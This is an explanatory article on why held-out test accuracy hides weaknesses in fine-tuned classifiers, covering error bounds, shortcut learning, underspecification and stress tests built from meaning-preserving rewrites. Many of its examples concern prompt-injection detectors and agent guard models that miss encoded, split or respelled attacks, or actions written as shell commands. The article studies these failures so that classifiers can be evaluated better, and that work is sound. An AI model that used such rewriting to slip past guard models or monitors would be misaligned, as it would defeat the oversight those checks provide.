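# Why held-out accuracy misses weaknesses in fine-tuned classifiers, and how to find them with meaning-preserving transformations

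## What a held-out test measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and a guard model labels a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action as safe or unsafe. Most classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold to assign the label.

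A two-label classifier can make two kinds of error. In a classifier that detects harmful inputs, a false positive is a harmless input labeled harmful, and a miss (or false negative) is a harmful input labeled harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Accuracy, the share of inputs labeled correctly, counts both kinds the same way.

Developers usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned from a very large body of text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples of the task. It adjusts the network's numerical weights, often along with a small new output layer that produces the label. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), a study of where fine-tuned behaviours arise inside a network, cites several lines of work suggesting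 that fine-tuning often re-uses abilities the pretrained model already has. That would explain why a few thousand labelled examples can be enough.

A network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so the developer needs other labelled examples to find out whether the training worked. Before training, the developer splits the labelled examples, usually at random, then trains on the larger part (the training set) and keeps the rest (the test set) for a held-out test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes scoring on benchmarks of this kind as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models. It takes little effort and produces a single number backed by a mathematical guarantee.

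### The guarantee and its conditions

Call a source of inputs, together with how often it produces each kind, a distribution. Let $e$ be the classifier's true error on some distribution, meaning the probability that it mislabels the next input, and let $\hat e$ be the share of $n$ test items that it got wrong. Nobody can observe $e$ directly. But if the test items come independently from that distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits how far $\hat e$ is likely to stray from it:

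$$P(|\hat e - e| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin that appears in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021):

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 2,000 test items and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69, and the margin is the square root of 3.69/4,000, or about 3 percentage points either way. A classifier that mislabels 20 of the 2,000 items has a measured error of 1%, and its true error is very unlikely to exceed 4%.

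This figure is conservative. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's bound is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For an error rate of 1%, the usual normal approximation puts the margin at about 0.4 points. The bound is attractive because it needs so few assumptions and doesn't depend on the size of the network, the training method or the subject matter.

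A held-out test requires the classifier to be fixed before anyone looks at its test results. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains what goes wrong otherwise. If a team scores twenty classifiers on one test set, at least one of the scores may well be misleading. And if the team uses the last result to design its next classifier, the old test items no longer count as a random sample for judging the new one.

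The more important condition here is that the test items and future inputs come from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. (The paper is mainly about underspecification, where many different decision rules reach the same held-out score.) Because the contract covers only average performance, it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular kind of input, and it no longer applies once inputs come from a different distribution.

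Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how large an error that lapse can cause. Fomin used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, then measured their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. On held-out items from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912. The 0.997 was still correct for the sources it came from. For the six datasets with official test splits, the gap in accuracy ranged from about 1 to 25 points. These classifiers were linear probes, which work from a language model's internal activations, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers.

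Classifier rankings seem to carry over to new datasets better than accuracies do. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that the order of image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark largely holds on other datasets, while their accuracies fail to replicate even between similar datasets. So a held-out test can be a decent way to choose between two classifiers even if it poorly predicts how often the chosen one will fail.

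### One input, written two ways

Moving to a new dataset changes many things at once. A classifier can also fail when the same content is written differently.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested sentiment classifiers on tweets that customers had sent to airlines. One test swapped two neighbouring letters in a tweet, changing "no thanks" to "no thakns". A rule that rewrites an input, such as this swap, is called a transformation. The swap is label-preserving because the customer's mood is the same in both tweets, so the correct label is too. The original tweet is the seed, the misspelt one is its variant, and the two form a matched pair. If a classifier gives the seed one label and the variant another, the change is a flip. At least one of the five classifiers in the study flipped on this pair.

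Two of the five were BERT and RoBERTa, widely used pretrained models that Ribeiro and colleagues had fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews to accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The typo flipped 5.2% of BERT's predictions and 3.8% of RoBERTa's. Swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, flipped 7.6% and 6.4%, and adding a random web address or user handle flipped 11.4% and 7.4%. These figures don't represent current failure rates, because the models are old and were tested on airline tweets rather than film reviews. Still, the method has the advantage of needing no correct labels. It compares two predictions from the same classifier, and if a label-preserving change flips the prediction, at least one of the two must be wrong.

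### How a rare form disappears in the average

Call the way an input is usually written in the training data its canonical form. Let $e_0$ be the classifier's error on canonical inputs, $e_T$ its error on inputs rewritten by a transformation $T$, and $q$ the share of all inputs that arrive in the rewritten form. The total error is then a weighted average:

$$e = (1-q)\,e_0 + q\,e_T$$

Suppose the classifier is excellent on canonical inputs, with $e_0$ = 1%, and terrible on rewritten ones, with $e_T$ = 80%.

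| Share of rewritten inputs ($q$) | Total error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 59.5% |

At $q$ = 0.5%, a test set of 2,000 items contains about ten rewritten ones. The classifier gets about eight of those wrong, plus about 20 of the other 1,990, so the developer counts about 28 errors instead of the 20 expected without rewritten items. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is well within the Hoeffding margin of 3 points, and also within the narrower margin from the normal approximation.

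The formula implies that $e$ is at least $q\,e_T$, so a known total error $e$ shows only that $e_T$ is at most $e/q$. When $q$ is no larger than $e$, this bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out. A classifier with a total error of 1.4% could therefore fail on every input in some form, provided that the form makes up no more than 1.4% of the distribution.

Scoring the ten rewritten items separately gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on them, because with ten items the Hoeffding margin is about 43 points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes 2,000 rewritten items, and at $q$ = 0.5% a developer would have to collect and label around 400,000 inputs to find that many. If a form turns up only once in 2,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance that a 2,000-item test set contains no example of it. The main practical reason to make variants deliberately is that applying the transformation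 to 2,000 seeds whose labels are already known yields 2,000 rewritten items at once.

### What can raise the share

A held-out test freezes $q$ at whatever it was when someone collected the data. After that, other people control it.

An adversary raises $q$ on purpose. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes how spammers got past early filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up telltale words with punctuation. In the paper's model, the adversary rewrites a message that the filter would catch whenever the gain from getting it through exceeds the loss from changing it. The data therefore change in response to the classifier, and $q$ is likely to grow fastest for the forms where $e_T$ is high.

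The adversary in this model rewrites only harmful messages, which makes overall accuracy even less informative. Suppose that 1% of the prompts reaching a guard model are harmful, and that everyone who sends one switches to the rewritten form in the example above. Then $q$ is only 1%, and the total error rises from 1% to about 1.8%, so accuracy stays above 98% even though the guard misses 80% of the harmful prompts.

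A new group of users can have a similar effect without any ill intent. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that detectors of AI-written text were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders but labelled as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Wording accounts for at least some of this difference, since false positives fell significantly when the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and rose when they simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays. If a school tested such a detector on its current pupils and then enrolled many students from abroad, $q$ would rise even though the detector had not changed.

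Groups of writers differ in more than wording, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that part of the measured effect in comparisons between them may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes. Comparing two versions of the same document avoids much of that problem. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English with versions revised by a professional human editor. For the documents from 2018 to 2022, practically every "AI" verdict is a false positive. MAGE, a trained detector, flagged 16.7% of these originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, but another tabulation in the paper puts the drop at 13.0 points, so its exact size is uncertain. Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities instead of labelled training examples, flagged more after editing, rising from 25.2% to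 31.6%. A detector fine-tuned from RoBERTa flagged about 93% of both. Park and colleagues applied the same threshold to all detectors without tuning it, so the changes between versions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

A change of input format can suddenly raise $q$ from 0 to 100%. Developers of guard models for AI agents mostly train and benchmark them on actions written in JSON, a structured data format, but deployed coding agents often write the same actions as shell commands or Python code. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) converted benchmark actions from one form to the other. The guard model TS-Guard wrongly blocked 7.8% of harmless actions written in JSON and 29% of the same actions written as shell commands. The rate for StepGuard, a newer guard from the same research group, barely changed.

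### When the held-out number is the right one

One can accept this arithmetic and still defend held-out accuracy. If rewritten inputs really make up 0.5% of the traffic, the total error is 1.4%, and an operator who cares about the total has the correct figure. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog post comparing ways to score classifiers, adds that accuracy is immediately understandable and is statistically stable, assuming only independent draws from one distribution.

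This is right as long as $q$ doesn't change and all errors are equally bad. A company that sorts its own archive of old documents by topic probably meets both conditions, because nobody is rewriting the documents and misfiling one is about as bad as misfiling another.

For most other uses, at least one of the two conditions looks doubtful. Provost and Fawcett argue in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that measuring performance by accuracy assumes a constant, fairly balanced mix of classes and equal error costs, and that neither is common in practice. Where harmless cases outnumber the interesting ones 999 to 1, a rule that labels every case "harmless" is 99.9% accurate but finds none of the interesting ones. Error costs can also be unequal. For example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

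They propose weighting each kind of error by its cost, and in one of their scenarios a miss costs 25 times as much as a false positive. At that ratio, if the eight errors on rewritten inputs in the 2,000-item test above are misses and the other 20 errors are false positives, the misses cost 200 units and the false positives cost 20. The misses are then fewer than a third of the errors but about nine tenths of the total cost, and they all come from a form that makes up 0.5% of the inputs. An operator with separate estimates of $e_0$ and $e_T$ can redo this calculation for any share of rewritten inputs and any costs, but can't recover those two rates from the held-out score alone.

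## Why the held-out set cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

A classifier that mislabels 1% of canonical inputs and 80% of rewritten ones has learned a rule that works on the first group but fails on the second. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, and any rule that produces matching outputs will do. Some of these rules rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, if nearly all the malicious prompts in a training set contain the word "ignore", a classifier can do well by checking for that word, whatever the rest of the prompt asks for.

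A held-out test can miss a shortcut for two reasons. The test set may contain the same pattern that the shortcut relies on in the training data, so that a classifier using the shortcut scores higher than one using the intended rule. Or the two rules may score about the same, so that the test gives the developer no reason to prefer either, and which one the classifier learns depends on the details of the training run.

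### When the shortcut scores higher

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a small simulation in which the shortcut beats the intended rule. Each item has a shape and a colour. The task is about shape, and a rule based on shape alone is right about 85% of the time. Colour is irrelevant to the task, but in the training data it matches the label with probability $p$, which the experimenter sets.

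At $p$ = 0.98, a rule based on colour alone would be right 98% of the time, 13 points better than the shape rule. With ordinary training, the classifier came to rely on colour, and its training accuracy rose toward 99%. Its accuracy was 14% on data where colour disagreed with the label 98% of the time. The shape rule stayed near 85% on both sets of data.

A held-out set from the same source as the training data has the same colours, so the colour rule would score higher on it than the shape rule. Collecting more test items would shrink the Hoeffding margin and make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

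Real datasets can contain many such regularities, especially when they are built from templates. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override an application developer's instructions by planting other instructions in the text a language model reads. The study built 5,441 synthetic prompts, mostly by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents and inserting a harmless or malicious instruction. It used these prompts to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained model that several published detectors are also based on.

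With a random 90:10 split, accuracy on the held-out prompts was 100.0% in all three training runs. But 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and every attack type among them also appeared in training. The shared openings alone can't explain the perfect score, since harmless and malicious prompts use the same task templates, but they do show that little in the held-out set was new.

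### When several rules tie

The other cause is underspecification. A machine learning pipeline consists of the data, the network and the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Developers often treat these predictors as interchangeable because their scores match.

A shortcut and the intended rule give nearly the same answers on inputs like the training data if both have low error there. Suppose two classifiers have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ on the training distribution. Wherever they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so they can disagree on at most a share $e_1 + e_2$ of that distribution. Two classifiers with 1% error each therefore agree on at least 98% of it. But if inputs in a particular form make up only a share $q$ of the distribution, the bound on disagreement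 within that form is $(e_1 + e_2)/q$. At $q$ = 0.5% the bound is 400%, which rules nothing out, so one classifier could get every input in that form right while the other gets every one wrong.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much such classifiers can differ in practice. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

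The 100 classifiers' held-out accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two classifiers gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. All 100 classifiers got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same classifiers on sentence pairs designed so that particular shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This is often right, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

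BERT is an old, small model, so the range isn't an estimate for current classifiers. Still, a developer who had trained any one of the 100 classifiers would have seen a score of about 84% and couldn't have told from it where in that range the classifier fell.

Both causes probably contributed. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs, since the only possible answers are that the implication holds or that it doesn't, and even the best run scored only modestly above that. So the word-overlap shortcut seems to have influenced all the runs to some extent, as expected if the training data rewarded it. The data were the same in every run, so only the other cause can explain the differences between runs.

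Akhi's detector shows a milder version of the same problem in a newer model. All three runs scored 100.0% on the random split. On a harder test with three attack types left out of training, their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. For two smaller versions of DeBERTa-v3, accuracy varied by 10 to 11 points. Three runs are too few to measure this variation well.

Training can also favor a shortcut over the intended rule when both give the same held-out accuracy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020) examines classifiers that rely on a shortcut even though the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. In its running example, cows mostly appear in meadows and camels in deserts. The classifier could tell them apart by the animal alone, but it still uses the background.

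If the shortcut and the intended rule score the same on the held-out set, some classifier with that score handles the rewritten inputs properly, and a developer may be able to find it by training several times and choosing among the results with an additional test. If the shortcut scores higher, giving it up lowers held-out accuracy, so a developer who selects by that score will reject the better classifier.

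### Tests that can separate the rules

An additional test has to include inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that do this.

A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and compares accuracy between the parts. For instance, a developer could score a guard model separately on English and non-English prompts. This requires no new data but only works for forms that are already common enough in the test set.

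A shifted test measures average accuracy on a distribution that differs from the training distribution in some chosen way. The inputs may come from another hospital, year or website, or the tester may make them by altering the original inputs.

In a contrastive test, the tester applies one or more transformations to each individual input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change. The typo and place-name tests on airline tweets were contrastive tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such tests partly because an average over a shifted dataset can hide finer patterns of failure.

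To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, they train several copies of the model that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then compare how much the copies' results vary on a stress test and on the held-out test. In McCoy's experiment, the results varied widely on the stress test but little on the held-out test. Testing a single copy can reveal a weakness, but not whether retraining would have produced a different one.

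### Leaving out a whole dataset

A convenient shifted test for detectors of malicious prompts is to leave one source dataset out of training and test on it, as Fomin did. The method comes from domain generalization, the study of how to train models that work on kinds of data absent from training. The drop in AUC from 0.997 to 0.912 was for probes on the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points relative to cross-validation, a form of held-out testing that rotates which items are set aside.

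A classifier could get a high held-out score on this benchmark by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without detecting attacks. After merging two of the 18 datasets, Fomin had 17. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and these eleven supplied about 61% of the 105,000 prompts. Based on the published label shares, a rule that identified each prompt's dataset and output that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time on a random split.

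Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for chance. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. With the raw activations as inputs instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

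A cue being available doesn't mean that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it, so Fomin looked at that classifier's coefficients. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

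If a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when training includes every dataset, and the lowest it falls when one dataset is left out is 1.9, its retention is 0.95 and its usefulness doesn't depend on any one source. If leaving out a particular dataset lowers the coefficient to 0.06, retention is 0.03, and the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Negative retention means the feature switched from counting toward one label to counting toward the other.

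Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 28% were shortcuts at a cutoff of 0.5, but the share ranged from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Some of these shortcuts only identified a source, for example by the formatting of an email archive. Others separated malicious from benign prompts well across the pooled data but lost their value when one dataset was missing, so comparing how often each feature fires on malicious and benign prompts wouldn't have caught them.

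Fomin explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. The mix of one-label datasets doesn't fully explain the gap either, since accuracy on five datasets with reasonable proportions of both labels was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out.

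Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google:

| Remedy | Change in overall result on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
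| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of them came near closing the gap of about 8 points. The second row is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on another. Fomin calls the tuning of these remedies reasonable but not exhaustive, so better-tuned versions might do more.

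The result fits earlier experience with images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared domain-generalization methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best of them.

### Leaving out a type of attack

A developer with only one dataset can instead leave a category out of training. Akhi removed three attack types from training: obfuscated instructions (encoded in base64, reversed or otherwise disguised), instructions split into two pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in languages other than English. The test set also used new documents and new wording for the instructions.

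Accuracy fell from 100.0% to 75.5%. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on this test set, less than ten points below the classifier. The failures were also uneven across attack types, which the average doesn't show. In a repeat of the experiment with almost the same overall accuracy, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even though the documents and wording were new. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions and only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones.

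Akhi then moved 24 obfuscated and split attacks into the training set. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on the remaining attacks of those types and the benign test prompts. It stayed high even when the test attacks used encodings and lead-in phrases absent from the 24 examples. An evaluation that splits the data by attack type would suggest that the problem was solved.

A further set of 200 prompts showed otherwise. Akhi wrote them in structures absent from the dataset, such as binary code or instructions split across JSON fields, and put a harmless instruction in half of them. The table gives the share the classifier labelled correctly.

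| Form and instruction | Without the 24 examples | With the 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% |

Average accuracy on the two encoded rows is about 58% without the extra examples and 53% with them, where guessing would give 50%. In both cases, the classifier could hardly tell whether encoded text was harmful or harmless. The 24 examples mainly changed its usual label for encoded text from benign to malicious. Average accuracy on split instructions fell from about 86% to 68%.

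The split by attack type couldn't reveal this, because its test set had no harmless prompts in either form. The shortcut "encoded means malicious" worked on both the extended training set and the test set. So a more demanding split can remove one shortcut from the test and leave another in place. Putting both a harmful and a harmless instruction into each form exposed the remaining shortcut.

### What a new dataset leaves mixed together

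Even a split that removes every shared shortcut would be a poor test of how a classifier handles rewriting. A new dataset differs from the old ones in topic, source, form and often the mix of labels, so a drop in accuracy is the combined effect of these changes.

Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left each out in turn, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. HarmBench may cover subjects that the other datasets lack, phrase its requests differently, or surround them with more context. The two detection rates don't show which explanation is right. The language model can matter just as much as the dataset. For a dataset of injections hidden in the responses of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

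Some of the drop may come from a poorly chosen threshold rather than a failure to separate the two labels. The best threshold on the classifier's score ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another, but the reported accuracies all used 0.5. A classifier can score nearly all malicious prompts above the benign ones and still have poor accuracy because the threshold is wrong for that source.

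When accuracy falls on a new dataset, the remedy depends on the cause. If the topic is unfamiliar, a developer could collect more examples of it. If the threshold is misplaced, they could move it, and if the form is unfamiliar, they could convert inputs to the canonical form before classifying them. A developer who knows only that accuracy fell has to guess which of these to try.

A matched pair removes most of the guesswork. The seed and its variant have the same topic, the same source and the same correct label, and the developer has chosen what differs. If a classifier catches a harmful request in plain English and misses the same request in base64, the encoding is responsible. (Typically the variant will also be longer, or contain unusual characters, so the tester may still need to find out which aspect of the encoding matters.)

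Testing on a left-out dataset can also miss a weakness altogether. Suppose all of a developer's datasets write an agent's actions in JSON, as most training sets for agent guard models do. Whichever dataset the developer leaves out, the test contains no shell commands, so the developer doesn't learn how the guard handles them. Fomin acknowledges that the method understates the gap when the datasets share a methodology, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

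### Accuracy on the line

A serious objection is that, across many benchmarks, classifiers with higher held-out accuracy also tend to be more accurate on other data. If held-out tests reward shortcuts, they should often do worse there. Harmful shortcuts may therefore be rare in practice, and developers may be able to rely on improving the held-out score.

The main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on the training distribution with its accuracy on a different one. When they applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to both accuracies, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. This transform is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a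 set of small photographs, and tested on a new collection built the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing the network's settings, the length of training or the number of training examples changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

This is strong evidence for the shifts they tested, and in those cases it supports choosing the model with the best held-out score. But Miller and colleagues also found that not all distribution shifts have linear trends. On slides of tissue from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

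They also offer a simple theory of why lines appear, and it suggests that deliberate rewriting should be an exception. In the theory, the two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and displaces the centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier whose weights don't depend on that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

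$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

where acc and acc′ are the accuracies before and after the shift. The right-hand side shrinks as $d$ grows, because in a space with very many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. The displacement then hardly affects any of the models, and they all stay close to one line.

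The guarantee no longer applies if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction deliberately rather than at random. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can then become highly non-linear. Spammers pick the direction this way when they try different wordings until one gets past the filter.

Later work has questioned what the benchmarks behind these lines can show. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (2022) cites Mania and Sra's explanation that many of them contain only mild shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the positive correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the correlation, which suggests that these benchmarks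 leave the harmful shortcuts intact. In the simulation with shapes and colours, this would be like testing on new shapes while keeping the colours 98% reliable, so the colour rule would still score well.

An average can also hide a subset on which the classifier with higher held-out accuracy does worse. Suppose a new dataset has two halves. Classifier A scores 80% on the first half and 70% on the second, and classifier B scores 94% and 64%. B has the higher average, 79% against 75%. If B also has the higher held-out accuracy, accuracy on the new dataset seems to rise with held-out accuracy, even though B is 6 points worse than A on the second half.

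Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with an algorithm that picks the examples on which the correlation between the two accuracies is lowest. In one set of wildlife photographs, the correlation across models was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Photographs in the subset more often had hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the rest resembled the training data, with animals centred and in daylight. They also trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to label online comments as toxic or not. On a subset of about half of the 52,823 test comments, models with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate.

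An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. They also checked whether the subsets were just collections of difficult items, but the most frequently misclassified examples gave a correlation near zero. At the fairly weak cutoff of −0.3 used for the comments, the largest subset covered only 6% of the images in a set of drawings and photographs, but about three quarters of the chest X-rays. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article about this research, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

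Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that labelling mistakes combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative, and that shortcuts can have the same effect.

### What the line tells a developer about one classifier

The objection has less force for someone with a single classifier to assess. A correlation describes how models compare with one another, and it doesn't depend on how well any of them perform. Suppose that accuracy on rewritten inputs follows an exact line with slope 1 and an offset of −3:

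$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) - 3$$

A classifier with 95% held-out accuracy would then get about 9% of the rewritten inputs right, and one with 99% would get 25%. The correlation is perfect, and the classifier that does better on the held-out test also does better on the rewritten inputs, but both are too inaccurate to use on them. With an offset of −0.5, the same two classifiers would score about 87% and 97%. Only labelled results on rewritten inputs can show which of these lines applies.

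Once fitted to other models, the line predicts a new model's average accuracy over the whole shifted dataset, so it doesn't show which forms the classifier fails on. It also can't distinguish between classifiers with the same held-out score, which developers often have to choose between. All 100 of McCoy's classifiers scored within 1.2 points of each other on the held-out test, so any line would predict almost the same accuracy for each of them on the subject-object swaps, but their actual accuracies spanned 66 points.

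## How fine-tuning can make a classifier depend on particular words

McCoy's 100 classifiers all started from the same pretrained network, and all seem to have relied on word overlap to some extent. That doesn't show whether the shortcut came from fine-tuning or the pretrained network was already biased toward it. Finding out requires comparing a specialised model with a similar unspecialised one on the same inputs.

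*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) makes such a comparison for scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administering Windows computers. The specialised model was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Cisco chat model for cybersecurity work, and the general-purpose model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with the same architecture and about 8 billion weights. Each model labelled scripts as malicious or benign. Fetterman concludes that the security training made the model more accurate on scripts in canonical form but also more dependent on the usual spelling of certain commands, so that respelling a command could get a malicious script past it.

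### Pairs that share a suspicious command

Malicious scripts often use commands that download a file or run text as code. Administrators also use these commands for legitimate work, so a classifier that only checked for them would be relying on a shortcut.

Fetterman guarded against this by pairing each malicious script with a benign one that contains the same suspicious command. Unlike a seed and its variant, the two scripts do different things and have different labels. The scripts came from a corpus of 2,556, with limits on length so that very long scripts wouldn't dominate. Fetterman started with 380 candidate pairs and kept the 293 in which the model labelled both scripts correctly.

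The pairs fall into seven families, one for each suspicious command, method or option. The family for a method that downloads files has 146 pairs. Two much smaller families matter most for the results. One has 19 pairs containing Invoke-WebRequest, which fetches data from a web address, and the other has 18 containing Invoke-Expression, which runs text as code.

The filter is suitable for studying how the model classifies scripts correctly, but because of it, we can't use the 293 pairs to measure how often the model errs on ordinary scripts.

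### Tracing the verdict through the network

Both networks have 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Fetterman used two kinds of intervention to look for the few heads that carry the evidence of malice.

In path patching, the experimenter runs the network on both scripts of a pair, replacing the outputs of chosen heads in the second run with their outputs from the first. If the second run's result moves toward the first script's label, those heads carry information that separates the two scripts. In head ablation, the experimenter disables the chosen heads and measures how much the malicious verdict weakens.

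The measure in both cases is the margin, the network's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign". A margin of $m$ corresponds to odds of $e^m$ to 1 in favor of "malicious". Patching one head in the first layer and three in layer 12 reduced Foundation-Sec's average margin from 4.71 to 1.10, or from odds of about 111 to 1 to about 3 to 1. It also changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Patching four heads in layer 12 reduced the margin slightly more, to 0.89, and also changed 87 verdicts. Ablating five heads in that layer lowered the margin by only 2.17, perhaps because other parts of the network can partly compensate for their loss.

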